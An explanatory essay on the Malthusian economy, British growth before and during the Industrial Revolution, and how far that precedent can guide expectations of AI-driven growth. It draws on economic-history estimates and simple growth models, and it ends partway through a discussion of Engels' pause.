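# The Malthusian economy before industry and the growing economy before AI

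## How did the economy of 1700 differ from today's?

The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, changed an economy of farms, workshops and muscle power into one of factories, machines and steam. It started a long rise in living standards that later spread to much of the world. Before it, output in most places grew so slowly that hardly anyone could have noticed within a lifetime. Economists and AI researchers often treat the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for what advanced AI might do to growth. Niall Kishtainy, who writes on the history of economics, places AI in a line with steam, electricity and computing in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

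Industry emerged in an agrarian world where output per head barely grew, whereas AI is arriving in a world economy that already grows by two to three percent a year, with a great deal of capital, worldwide trade and states that collect and spend large shares of national income. An acceleration that began near zero growth may therefore be a poor guide to the size, duration or form of one that begins at two to three percent, though not necessarily to all three.

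### Output, productivity and doubling times

Total output is the value of all goods and services that an economy produces in a year. It is called gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and world product for the world. Output per head is total output divided by population. The distinction matters before 1800 because the two could move in opposite directions. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010 draft; published as a book in 2015) estimates that England's total output fell by 0.6 percent a year between the 1340s and the first decade of the 1400s. Output per head rose by 0.7 percent a year over the same period because the Black Death had killed people faster than production shrank.

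Productivity, or total factor productivity (TFP), is the output that an economy obtains from a given amount of land, labour and capital. Nobody observes it directly. Economists work it out as what remains after they have counted the growth of the inputs:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + β × growth of labour + θ × growth of land + growth of productivity

The weights α, β and θ are the shares of capital, labour and land in the costs of production. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If capital grows by 2 percent, labour by 1 percent and land not at all, the inputs account for 1.1 points of growth (0.6 from capital and 0.5 from labour). If output grew by 1.6 percent, productivity grew by the remaining 0.5 points. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, notes that the economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder "some sort of measure of our ignorance". Because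 productivity is calculated as a remainder, the figure includes any error in counting workers or machines.

Growth rates are hard to picture, and doubling times are easier. An economy that grows at a rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g) every year, so it doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 0.1 percent a year doubles in 693 years. At 1 percent it doubles in just under 70 years, at 3 percent in about 23, and at 30 percent in about 2.6. The exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. When g is small, ln(1 + g) is almost equal to g, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the right result. This shortcut is less accurate for fast growth. At 30 percent, it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

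An economy that grew at 0.1 percent a year until 1700 would have been half as large around the year 1000. At 1 percent, an economy doubles once in a seventy-year lifetime, and at 3 percent it doubles three times. At 30 percent, which writers on AI often take as the threshold of "explosive" growth, output would nearly triple in four years.

The economist Robin Hanson also used doubling times in a 2000 paper, which described history as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant growth rates that give way to one another fairly abruptly. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, sketches three such phases. The first, before agriculture, lasted for millions of years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and modern growth about 200 years ago, and each phase was far shorter and faster than the one before. Hanson estimated that if another change of mode came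 and resembled the earlier ones, the economy would have "a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less". If output doubled every two weeks, it would double 26 times in a year and increase about 67 million times. Even the case that Hanson called "slow", doubling every two years, means growth of 41 percent a year.

Not everyone accepts the division into modes. Growth may instead have sped up more or less continuously as the world economy got larger, in which case the Industrial Revolution continued an earlier trend. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, reports in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) that the revolution falls almost exactly on that trend, but it calls its analysis "very crude" and disclaims any considered view. What one should expect after today's growth rate depends on which account is right, and also on what the economy of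 1700 was like.

### Britain and the world, around 1700 and in the 2020s

Growth rates here are percentages a year, and shares are percentages of total output unless the row names something else.

| | Britain, around 1700 | World, around 1700 | Britain, 2020s | World, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total output | 0.5 to 0.7 (1700–60) | a few tenths at most | about 1 | about 3 |
| Growth of output per head | 0.2 to 0.3 (1700–60) | close to 0 | between 0 and 1 | about 2 |
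| Population growth | 0.3 (1700–60) | a few tenths at most | between 0.5 and 1 | about 1 |
| Share of workers in farming | about 45 (men) | a large majority | about 1 | about 25 |
| Investment | roughly 2 to 4 | no usable figure | about 18 | about 25 |
| Trade | no matching figure; merchants and shippers in foreign trade earned about 4 | no usable figure | about 60 (exports plus imports) | about 60 (exports plus imports) |
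| Taxes | 8 (average for the century) | no usable figure | 36 (2022–23) | from about 10 to about 45, by country |

The entries for the 2020s, except the British tax share, are round numbers that show only the rough scale. The older figures need more caution, some more than others.

British growth is the best documented. Broadberry and colleagues estimated farm output from manorial accounts, inventories of goods farmers left at death, and later farm accounts, multiplying acreage by yield and the number of animals by output per animal. Where they could, they measured industry by physical volume, as with tin, iron, coal and wool. They found services harder to measure, and for the years before 1700 they assumed that housing and domestic service grew as fast as population.

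Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British output grew 0.63 percent a year between 1700 and 1760, which means doubling in about 110 years. An earlier estimate by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley was 0.69 percent, and the newer series gives 0.52 percent if one compares ten-year averages instead of single years. Using ten-year averages also lowers the growth of output per head from 0.31 percent to 0.21 percent, which lengthens the doubling time from about 220 years to about 330. When growth is this slow, small absolute errors are large relative errors. Over the longer run, Broadberry and colleagues see a slow climb from the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution, while the economic historian Gregory Clark, who worked from wages, rents and returns on capital, saw stagnation.

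The investment figure is rougher. Fixed investment probably ran at 2 to 4 percent of British output in the centuries before industry, but historians' estimates of domestic investment in the 1760s range from about 3 to 8 percent, partly because they value buildings and machines at different prices. The trade figure for 1700 is not comparable with the modern one. It is the share of services in output (34 percent) multiplied by the share of foreign trade and transport within services (11 percent), using weights from Broadberry and colleagues, and it measures what merchants and shipowners earned for their work. The modern figure counts the full value of the goods and services that cross the border, so the jump from 4 to 60 percent overstates the change.

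For the world as a whole in 1700, only a description in words, without numbers, seems defensible. The standard source, the Maddison Project, collects income estimates for 169 countries. Its latest update adds series for 13 countries that reach back to centuries before industry, but most of humanity in 1700 still lacks a comparable record. Estimates also depend on how researchers convert old incomes into a common currency. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares the biases of three conversion methods.

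The overall pattern of growth is much more certain than the exact figures. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre, in *The Maddison Project* (2024), dates the acceleration of the world economy to after 1820, despite earlier pockets of growth. It reports that average output per head rose by 1,271 percent from then to 2020, a nearly fourteenfold increase. This is equivalent to growing 1.3 percent a year, or doubling about every 53 years. The average understates the recent rate because it includes the slow early decades as well as the fast ones after 1945.

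British output per head grew so slowly in the early 2020s that its growth rate barely differed from that of 1700–60. The world economy as a whole grows at two to three percent a year, but some rich countries grow more slowly. Today's Britain differs from the Britain of the early 1700s mostly in its level of income and the make-up of its economy.

### Britain was not the typical economy of 1700

The world of 1700 was poor and agrarian, but the Industrial Revolution began in one of its richer countries. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per head in Britain was about 1,500 dollars at 1990 international prices, which correct for differences in the cost of living, compared with about 1,400 in Italy and 730 in India. Of the countries they compare, only Holland, at 2,100, was clearly ahead of Britain. They cite 400 dollars as a guide to the lowest plausible average income for any society,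 and Britain's was nearly four times that. Even so, about 18 percent of people in England lived at bare subsistence in 1688.

England's income had also been rising, very slowly, for centuries. Broadberry estimates that output per head grew by an average of 0.13 percent a year between the Domesday survey of 1086 and 1700, a rate that doubles income in about 530 years. Between 1700 and 1870, which includes the whole Industrial Revolution, the British average was still only 0.48 percent. In his view, Britain pulled ahead more because its income seldom fell than because it rose quickly, whereas Italy and Spain repeatedly lost what they had gained.

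Britain in 1700 depended less on farming than most of the world did. Agriculture supplied 28 percent of its output, less than industry (38 percent) or services (34 percent). In *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011) argue that much of the move out of farming came before 1700. The published version, *When did Britain industrialise?* (2013), puts agriculture's share of the whole labour force at 37 percent by 1759. The share in 1700 is less settled. One recent reading of a social table from 1688 puts 46 percent of working men in farming, while an older reading of the same table gave nearly 56 percent. Research at Cambridge supports the early date. According to a City AM report, *Industrial Revolution*, it found that Britain's share of workers in manufacturing was three times that of France by 1700. These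 people worked in workshops and cottages, since factories came later.

The quality of government is harder to show in a table. Taxes took 8 percent of output, compared with 36 percent today, partly because smuggling held revenue down and officials taxed what they could catch at the port, the factory or the brewery gate. But *300 years of UK public finance data*, from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal watchdog, describes the government's access to credit as a strategic advantage over its rivals. Before the Bank of England was founded in 1694, the Crown borrowed from goldsmiths at up to 30 percent interest. The Bank widened the pool of lenders and lowered the rate, and over the eighteenth century the state was able to raise its debt from 22 percent of output to 155 percent on the eve of the Napoleonic Wars.

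Britain spent that money on five major wars. In 2022–23, health and social security alone took 19 percent of output, more than twice the share taken by all taxes in the eighteenth century. Kishtainy counts the ability of present-day governments to steer the economy as a big difference from the early nineteenth century, and the budget figures support this, at least in showing that governments now have more money to do it with. Still, the contrast between 1700 and today is one of degree, since Britain in 1700 lay somewhere between the world average of its day and a modern economy in income, commerce and public credit.

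The size of the historical jump depends on where one starts counting, which complicates any simple use of the precedent. British output growth rose from 0.63 percent a year in 1700–60 to 2.4 percent in 1830–70, an increase of 1.8 percentage points, or a factor of 3.8. Adding 1.8 points to an economy growing at 3 percent gives 4.8 percent and a doubling time of 15 years, which would be a strong boom. Multiplying 3 percent by 3.8 gives 11 percent and a doubling time of six and a half years. If one starts instead from a farming-era rate of 0.1 percent and ends at the modern 3 percent, growth rose thirtyfold. Another thirtyfold rise would bring growth to 90 percent a year, with output doubling in about 13 months. To choose among these calculations, one needs to know what kept growth so low before industry.

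## How did a Malthusian economy hold incomes down, and how firmly?

The classic explanation for the low growth of farming economies comes from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that when people had more to eat, they married earlier and fewer of their children died, and that the larger population then had to live off the same land. In the long run, better farming would produce more people but leave each of them about as poor as before. Economists call such an economy Malthusian. *The Malthusian Trap*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the word describes a relationship between population and income, not a standard of living. People in a Malthusian economy can be miserable or fairly comfortable, depending on the income at which the population stops growing.

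### Land, wages and population

The standard model has two parts, and the first is an equation for production:

Y = A Z^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, A is productivity, Z is land and L is labour. The exponent a is the land share, the percentage by which output rises when land alone rises by one percent (θ in the previous section's growth-accounting formula). Z is fixed because nobody can make more land. Suppose a is 0.5 and the number of workers doubles. Output rises by only 41 percent, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41, and output per worker falls by 29 percent because each worker has half as much land.

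If employers compete for workers, they go on hiring until the last worker adds just as much to output as he costs. The real wage W is therefore the extra output from one more worker, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

W = (1−a) A (Z/L)^a

In terms of growth rates, with land constant, this becomes

growth of wages = growth of productivity − a × growth of labour

The second part of the model describes how population responds to wages:

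growth of population = c + γ ln W

γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income, and c stands for everything else that affects births and deaths, such as disease, war and marriage customs. Together, the two equations describe the Malthusian feedback, in which higher wages make the population grow faster and a larger population lowers wages.

Suppose a new crop permanently raises productivity by 10 percent in an economy where the population had been constant. Wages rise by 10 percent at first, but the population then grows until wages are back where they began. With a land share of 0.5, this happens when the population is 21 percent larger (1.1 squared). Total output is also 21 percent higher, so output per head has not changed.

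If productivity grows continuously, wages can settle at a constant level only when their growth rate is zero. Setting the left-hand side of the wage-growth equation to zero gives

growth of labour = growth of productivity / a

With a land share of 0.5, productivity growth of 2 percent a decade can support population growth of 4 percent a decade without wages falling. Wages fall if the population grows faster than that and rise if it grows more slowly. Adding capital to the model does not change this condition as long as the return on capital is constant. Tepper and Borowiecki (2013), in *Accounting for Breakout in Britain*, also built a model around the fastest population growth an economy can sustain.

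### Did better technology make countries richer or more crowded?

If Malthus was right, technologically advanced countries before industry should have had more people per square kilometre than less advanced ones, but not higher incomes. This is hard to test by comparing technology with population, because crowded places may also have invented more. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, therefore needed a measure of technology that did not depend on a country's population in 1500.

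Ashraf and Galor used the number of years since a country's inhabitants had taken up farming as a proxy for its level of technology. Early farmers could feed people who did not grow food, including scribes, craftsmen and officials, and this gave their societies a head start in technology. Ashraf and Galor found that the head start had lasted to the year 1000, when countries with a 1 percent longer history of farming scored 0.37 percent higher on an index of communications technology and 0.38 percent higher on one of transport, but only 0.07 percent higher on one of industry. They also measured land quality by the percentage that was arable and its suitability for crops, and allowed for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and differences between continents.

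Across 147 countries, defined by their modern borders, a 1 percent longer history of farming went with a 1.09 percent higher population density in 1500, and 1 percent more productive land went with a 0.58 percent higher density. Ashraf and Galor then tested whether an earlier start caused higher density. Farming began sooner where there were more species of wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, so they used the number of these species to predict when each country began to farm. In the 96 countries with the necessary data, they estimated that a 1 percent longer history of farming raised density by 2.08 percent.

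Income figures for 1500 exist for far fewer countries. In the 31 that have them, a 1 percent longer history of farming raised population density by 1.34 percent but income per head by only 0.16 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A 1 percent increase in land quality raised density by 0.58 percent and income per head by 0.04 percent. A country that had farmed for twice as long as another would therefore have had about two and a half times the density but an income per head only 12 percent higher.

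With only 31 countries, the test cannot rule out an effect of technology on income. The margin of error around the 0.16 percent estimate extends to a little over 0.4 percent, and at that value the country with twice the farming history would be about a third richer. The population result is much better established than the income result.

The test could also be circular. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and if he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone before industry was about equally poor, the test would only recover his assumption. Ashraf and Galor note that Maddison denied this. They also gave less weight to countries that shared an identical income figure with others, since guesses would tend to cluster, and the estimated effect of early farming on income in 1500 changed only from 0.16 to 0.17 percent. In a separate comparison, they found that countries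 whose technology had advanced more between 1000 BC and AD 1 had larger gains in population density over the following thousand years, without noticeably larger gains in income. Comparing changes removes the effect of any fixed trait of a country, such as its climate.

The test doesn't show how fast the Malthusian feedback worked. Countries had thousands of years to turn better technology into more people, so even a very weak response would have had time to take full effect. Measuring how firmly population growth held incomes down over a century or two requires a long record from a single place.

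### Separating productivity from plague in England

England has such a record, but its wages are a misleading guide to productivity. Real wages rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440, mostly because plague had killed so many workers. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) try to separate the effects of such population changes on wages from the effects of productivity changes between 1250 and 1870.

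The argument starts from a graph of real wages against population in England. Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose. Between 1450 and 1600 the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had not risen, because otherwise the same number of people on the same land would have earned more. After 1630 the points start to move off the old curve, toward higher wages at a given population, which is a sign of rising productivity.

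Putting numbers on the graph requires knowing how much wages fall when the population rises. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated this from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and had nothing to do with the state of English technology. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. The comparison implies that wages rise by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in population. At that rate, compounded, the estimated 32 percent loss of population in the Black Death would have raised wages by roughly 31 percent.

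In a model with only land and labour, the figure of 0.7 would be the land share. But people also adjust how much capital they use when the population changes. Bouscasse and colleagues allow for this and estimate a land share of 0.54. That estimate depends on how easily labour can replace land. If the two are poor substitutes, wages react more sharply to population than the land share would suggest, and the true share is below 0.54.

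Given the slope, any change in wages that population and capital cannot explain counts as a change in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth between 1250 and 1590, then growth of about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, with a likely range of 1 to 4 percent. At 2 percent a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double and rises by just under 50 percent over two centuries.

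Growth most likely began in the decade of 1600 in both the simplest version of the model and more elaborate ones, but the date is uncertain. In the simplest version, the probability that growth had begun is 59 percent before 1640 and 73 percent before 1680. The estimated rate depends on what else the model includes. The simplest version, which leaves out capital, puts productivity growth after 1600 at 4 percent a decade. Adding capital lowers the estimate to 3 percent, because the effects of investment are no longer counted as productivity growth. The estimate falls to 2 percent only if the model also lets the land share decline after 1760.

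The method also assumes that workers earned what they added to output. Many medieval employers could force people to work for less. Underpayment by a constant proportion would not affect the results, but if coercion faded, the resulting rise in wages would look like a rise in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using the pay of unskilled building workers, who were freer to choose their employers than villeins, who were unfree tenants. They think the remaining bias is small because coercion faded slowly.

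### How quickly did population eat up a gain?

The same model gives a surprisingly small estimate of γ, the response of population to income. Bouscasse and colleagues summarise it as a rise in population growth of about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade when real income doubles. The lower figure is slightly too high, because it is the effect of a 100-log-point rise in income, which is a factor of 2.7. For an exact doubling, the same estimate gives about 2 points. A doubling of income, which would have transformed a medieval labourer's life, therefore raised population growth by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

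The two ends of the range come from different assumptions about how much people worked. If the number of working days per year never changed, γ is 0.03. But the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf have estimated that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death, then gradually more, until they worked much harder than before the plague. If workers took part of their gains as free time, day wages overstate the rise in annual income in the fifteenth century. Accounting for the changes in working days lowers the estimated rise in income between 1270 and 1440 from 161 percent to 70 percent and raises γ to 0.09.

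The higher figure, 0.09, is also better established statistically, since its range of 0.05 to 0.14 excludes zero. The figure of 0.03, which assumes constant working days, has a range of −0.06 to 0.12, so it is consistent with population not responding to income at all. However, historians disagree about how much working days changed, and earlier indirect estimates by Gregory Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf suggested only modest shifts.

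A weak response means a slow recovery. Half of the population loss and half of the wage rise from a plague would remain after 115 years if γ is 0.09, and after 356 years if it is 0.03. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson 2022), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the project, put this half-life at roughly 150 years. Other researchers, using different methods, have estimated 107 and 431 years for England. The estimates differ by a factor of four, but even the shortest is longer than a human lifetime. Wages also stayed high after 1348 because further plagues and other setbacks kept pushing the population down until about 1500.

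England does not seem to have been unusual in this. Population also recovered very slowly in Valencia after Spain expelled the Moriscos, its converts from Islam and their descendants, in 1609. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports that earlier studies of pre-industrial Europe often found that population growth responded to income, but too weakly to stop wages from rising when productivity rose.

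A slow feedback is compatible with the results across countries. With a half-life of 115 years, less than 1 percent of a gain in income would remain after a thousand years. Even with a half-life of 356 years, only about 14 percent would. The Malthusian feedback could thus be weak within a lifetime and still erase most of a gain in income over the millennia that separated early farmers from late ones.

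### Where wages settle when productivity keeps growing

Popular accounts of the Malthusian economy often assume that wages always returned to bare subsistence. This does not follow from the model if productivity keeps growing. For wages to be constant, the population has to grow at the rate of productivity growth divided by the land share, and people only have that many surviving children if their incomes are high enough. Writing μ for the growth of productivity, the two equations give

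μ/a = c + γ ln W

If productivity does not grow, the left-hand side is zero. Subtracting that case from the general one removes c, and the ratio of the two wage levels is

W (with growth) / W (without growth) = e^(μ/(aγ))

Wages therefore settle at a higher level when productivity grows faster, when land matters less to production, or when population responds less to income. The table shows this level for productivity growth of 2 percent a decade, using both sets of estimates for England. The last row assumes that wages start from the zero-growth level and close half the remaining gap, measured in logarithms, in each half-life.

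| | Constant working days | Changing working days |
|---|---|---|
| Land share (a) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Response of population to income (γ) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Population growth that keeps wages constant, per decade | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Wage in the long run, relative to zero growth | 3.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Half-life of the adjustment | 356 years | 115 years |
| Wage after 200 years, relative to zero growth | about 1.5 times | about 1.4 times |

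The figure of 3.4 is unreliable because it comes from dividing by γ, which may be zero. If γ were zero, wages would never settle but would keep rising for as long as productivity outpaced population growth from other causes. The two versions still agree closely about the first two centuries, because a weaker population response lets wages rise further in the end but makes them take much longer to get there.

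When the estimate allows for changes in the number of days worked, productivity growth after 1600 is higher, at 3 percent a decade. Growth at that rate would eventually double wages, and growth at 6 percent a decade would quadruple them. Critics of Malthus have pointed to the "golden ages" of the pre-industrial world, including ancient Rome, Song China and seventeenth-century Holland, when living standards rose for generations. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, complains that Clark explains almost all of human history by population growth leading to misery. Bouscasse and colleagues show that a Malthusian economy can have golden ages too, because a few centuries of modest progress are enough to lift wages well above their old level, and wages take centuries to sink back once progress stops.

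The model also allows countries with the same technology to have lasting differences in income. The wage at zero growth depends on c, which in turn depends on hygiene, violence, contraception and the age at which people marry. A society where people married late could stay richer than its neighbours indefinitely. This could explain why output per head in Britain was about twice India's in 1700, but so could a difference in productivity growth.

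### The dispute over English growth

Economic historians still disagree about whether pre-industrial England grew. Clark, the most pessimistic, estimates productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, because if an economy gets more output from the same inputs, the owners of at least some of those inputs must be earning more. He finds that productivity was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 95 percent between 1500 and 1850. Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 percent over the same period.

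Clark conceded that the swings in his series, if real, would be "quite inexplicable". Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the gap to an error in his 2010 figures that created a false drop of about 22 percent between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark corrected it in 2016. Much of the rest has to do with rents and the weights that Clark gave to land, labour and capital. Feudal tenancies make rents before 1650 very hard to measure. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fall by 32 percent in Clark's 2010 series but rise by 45 percent in his 2016 series. An estimate that needs only wages and population before 1760, along with some data on rates of return, is less exposed to this problem. But it still depends on Clark's work for the wages and most of the medieval population data.

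Unlike Clark, Broadberry and colleagues find that output per head rose slowly from the Middle Ages onward. Some of that rise could have happened without productivity growth, because the survivors of the Black Death had more land each. The main disagreement is about what came next. Building labourers' wages lost their gains between 1450 and 1600 as the population recovered, whereas Broadberry and colleagues hold that British income seldom fell. Part of the difference may be that labourers worked more days a year, which can keep up annual income when the day wage drops. Building labourers may also have been unrepresentative of the country. When Bouscasse and colleagues put Broadberry and colleagues' medieval population figures into their own model, their productivity series barely changed, so the disagreement is not mainly about population size.

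Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, looked directly at births, deaths and wages. Malthus distinguished "positive checks", by which hardship raises the death rate, from "preventive checks", by which it lowers the birth rate, for instance because couples put off marriage. Crafts and Mills confirm that real wages had no lasting trend until the end of the eighteenth century, as one would expect of a Malthusian economy. But they find no positive check, and the preventive check broke down in the middle of the seventeenth century. On this reading, wages stayed flat for the next century and a half because population happened to grow about as fast as the economy could support, not because Malthusian feedback held them down.

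Bouscasse and colleagues give some reason to think that population growth still responded to income. England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. Given the actual wages and working days of those years, the version of their model that lets working days change reproduces most of the increase. They estimated the model on data that include the same period, though, so this is weaker support than a successful forecast would be. Both pairs of findings are consistent with a feedback too weak to hold wages near any fixed level for long.

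### Is "stagnation" the right word?

English productivity was stagnant, or nearly so, between 1250 and 1600. Michael Kremer estimates that world population grew by 0.6 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500. If wages were constant, productivity must have grown at that rate multiplied by the land share. Bouscasse and colleagues use their slope of 0.7 for that share, which gives 0.4 percent a decade. This rate is too low to distinguish from zero in their data for England, and would have raised productivity by about 15 percent in three and a half centuries.

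"Stagnation" describes incomes less well than it describes productivity. English labourers in 1440 earned more than two and a half times as much per day as those of 1270, though their descendants lost most of that gain. The higher wages lasted for several generations, even if wages over five hundred years look flat apart from this large rise. Productivity was also growing after 1600, a century and a half before the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution.

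The weakness of the feedback also means that population growth only partly explains why incomes grew so slowly. If the English population had not grown between 1600 and 1800, the gains from higher productivity would not have been spread over more workers. With productivity growing 2 to 3 percent a decade, and some extra capital to go with it, wages would have risen by roughly 0.26 to 0.4 percent a year, several times slower than world output per head grows today. Population growth did absorb much of what little progress there was, and over a millennium it could absorb nearly all of it. But even without population growth, English wages would have taken about two centuries or more to double, because productivity grew so slowly.

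## Why did the Industrial Revolution take so long?

British output per worker rose by 64 percent between 1770 and 1860, or 0.55 percent a year, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020). This period included the cotton mill, James Watt's steam engine and the railway. World output per head now grows at about 2 percent a year, which would produce the same gain in 25 years.

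At least four things slowed the Industrial Revolution. Land was scarce, and a growing population absorbed much of the economy's gains. The industries with new machines employed a small part of the workforce. Steam engines took most of a century to become cheap and efficient. And other countries adopted the new techniques decades or generations after Britain. Scarce land and population growth were features of the Malthusian economy, so they are no reason to expect a slow transition today. The other three could slow a new technology in any economy, though the conditions of 1770 may have made those delays longer.

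### Two ways of producing the same good

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, showed that an economy could leave the Malthusian condition through steady technical progress alone, without any change in its laws or tastes. (Robert Solow's model of modern growth has capital and labour but no land.) In their model, people can produce the same good on a family farm, which needs land, or in a factory, which does not:

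farm output = A_farm × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × Z^0.3

factory output = A_factory × K^0.4 × L^0.6

K, L and Z are capital, labour and land, and each technique has its own productivity, A. Doubling capital and labour doubles factory output but raises farm output by only 62 percent, because the amount of land stays the same.

Nobody builds a factory until it pays. If w is the wage and r is the rent on a unit of capital, factories become profitable when

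A_factory > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is the cost of producing one unit of output in a factory with a productivity of 1, using the cheapest mix of workers and machines. In a Malthusian economy this cost is roughly constant in the long run, because population growth reverses any rise in wages. Factory productivity therefore eventually crosses the threshold if it grows at all, which is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable. If productivity starts at half the required level, the wait is one doubling time, which is several centuries when growth is very slow. This progress doesn't affect output during the wait, because nobody is using the technique yet.

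The model takes the growth of factory productivity as given, though it is not obvious how people would improve factories that nobody has built. Hansen and Prescott interpret this growth as an increase in useful knowledge. They show that economic growth can change abruptly without an abrupt change in the progress of knowledge.

In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, less than 1 percent of capital and labour remains on farms after three 35-year generations. This shift is probably too fast for Britain. They chose the growth of factory productivity to match the growth of output per head after the Second World War, which gives nearly 13 percent a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity actually grew 5 percent a decade in the early nineteenth century.

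Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk later applied the model to English data from 1245 to 1845 in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (2020). They assumed that factory productivity grew by about 4 percent a decade until 1870. In the model, the factory technique uses 12 percent of labour and 31 percent of capital in 1745. It passes 95 percent of capital in 1870 and 95 percent of labour in 1895, so the transition takes about 150 years. Hansen and colleagues set productivity so that factories would become profitable in 1745, so the model does not predict the starting date. They also changed other settings, but a longer transition is to be expected when the new technique improves more slowly.

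The Malthusian feedback may even have made industry start earlier. Clark's disputed figures show farm productivity falling after the fifteenth century, and Hansen and colleagues replaced that fall with steady growth in their model. Factories still became profitable in 1745, because population growth reversed the rise in wages that might have delayed them. *On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023) reaches a similar result with a simpler model that leaves out capital. In that model, faster population growth lowers the growth of output per head before the transition, but it also makes the transition start sooner, because crowding reduces what another worker can add on the land.

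The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it worth inventing machines that saved labour and burned fuel. In Hansen and Prescott's model, by contrast, high wages only make factory goods more expensive, because the model leaves out decisions about what to invent. If Allen is right, an economy that kept wages low would also have weakened the incentive to mechanise.

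### How land became less important

Land mattered much less to British production by 1860 than it had a century before. Bouscasse and colleagues infer this from rents. After 1760, many more workers and much more capital shared the same land. If land had remained as important, competition for it should have driven rents up steeply, but rents rose only modestly. They estimate that land's share in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, while capital's rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36.

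The same growth in capital and labour raises output more when the land share is lower. According to Crafts, capital grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1830 and 1860 and labour by 1.3 percent. This would have raised output by 0.97 percent a year with the shares of 1760 (0.23 × 2.9 + 0.23 × 1.3) and by 1.48 percent with the shares of 1860. The difference of half a percentage point a year is large for an economy growing by 2.3 percent.

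When Bouscasse and colleagues hold the land share constant, they need productivity growth of 16 percent a decade after 1810 to explain why wages rose despite a fast-growing population. When they let the land share fall, they need only 5 percent, with a likely range of 3 to 8 percent. They therefore attribute much of the faster growth in output to the declining importance of land. They acknowledge that this partly depends on how a model classifies new technology. A steam pump that replaces horses and their pasture counts as higher productivity in a simple model and as a lower land share in a more detailed one.

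Crafts uses ordinary growth accounting and estimates almost the same productivity growth, at 0.38 percent a year for 1800–30 and 0.64 percent for 1830–60, or about 5 percent a decade on average. The two calculations are not fully independent because they use the same historical series for capital. In the figures that Crafts uses, rents fell from 22 percent of national income in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. These shares are well below those that Bouscasse and colleagues infer for land from wages and population, but land's share falls by about half or more in both cases.

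The main physical reason was that, before coal was widely used, the economy ran on muscle and wood and so needed land for its energy. Horses needed fodder, workers needed food and firewood needed forest. The historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, show that coal use in England and Wales rose twentyfold between 1700 and 1850, from 84 to 1,689 petajoules a year, while energy from all other sources rose only from 85 to 146 petajoules.

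### Engels' pause

Wages rose much less than one might expect from these changes. Bouscasse and colleagues find that wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was growing, and in other wage series the stagnation continues a few decades into the nineteenth century. Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

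Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the delay to population growth, which offset most of the gain from better techniques. Crafts reports that population growth rose from about 0.36 percent a year in 1700–70 to 1.13 percent in 1770–1820. The pre-industrial economy could have supported growth of a little under 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. By 1820 there were 35 percent more people than that limit allowed, which he calculates would once have cut wages by about 25 percent, or 19 percent if the effect is compounded. Real earnings instead rose by 12 percent over the fifty years, so on this view it was an achievement that wages did not fall.

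Engels argued instead that the owners of capital kept the gains. Allen's 2009 estimates seem to support him. They show labour's share of national income falling from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, while the profit share rose from 26 to 47 percent. Writers on AI have taken this as a warning that machines can enrich their owners for decades before workers benefit.

Crafts objects to the price index behind the estimates. Labour's share is the wage divided by output per worker:

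labour's share = (money wage / price of output) / output per worker

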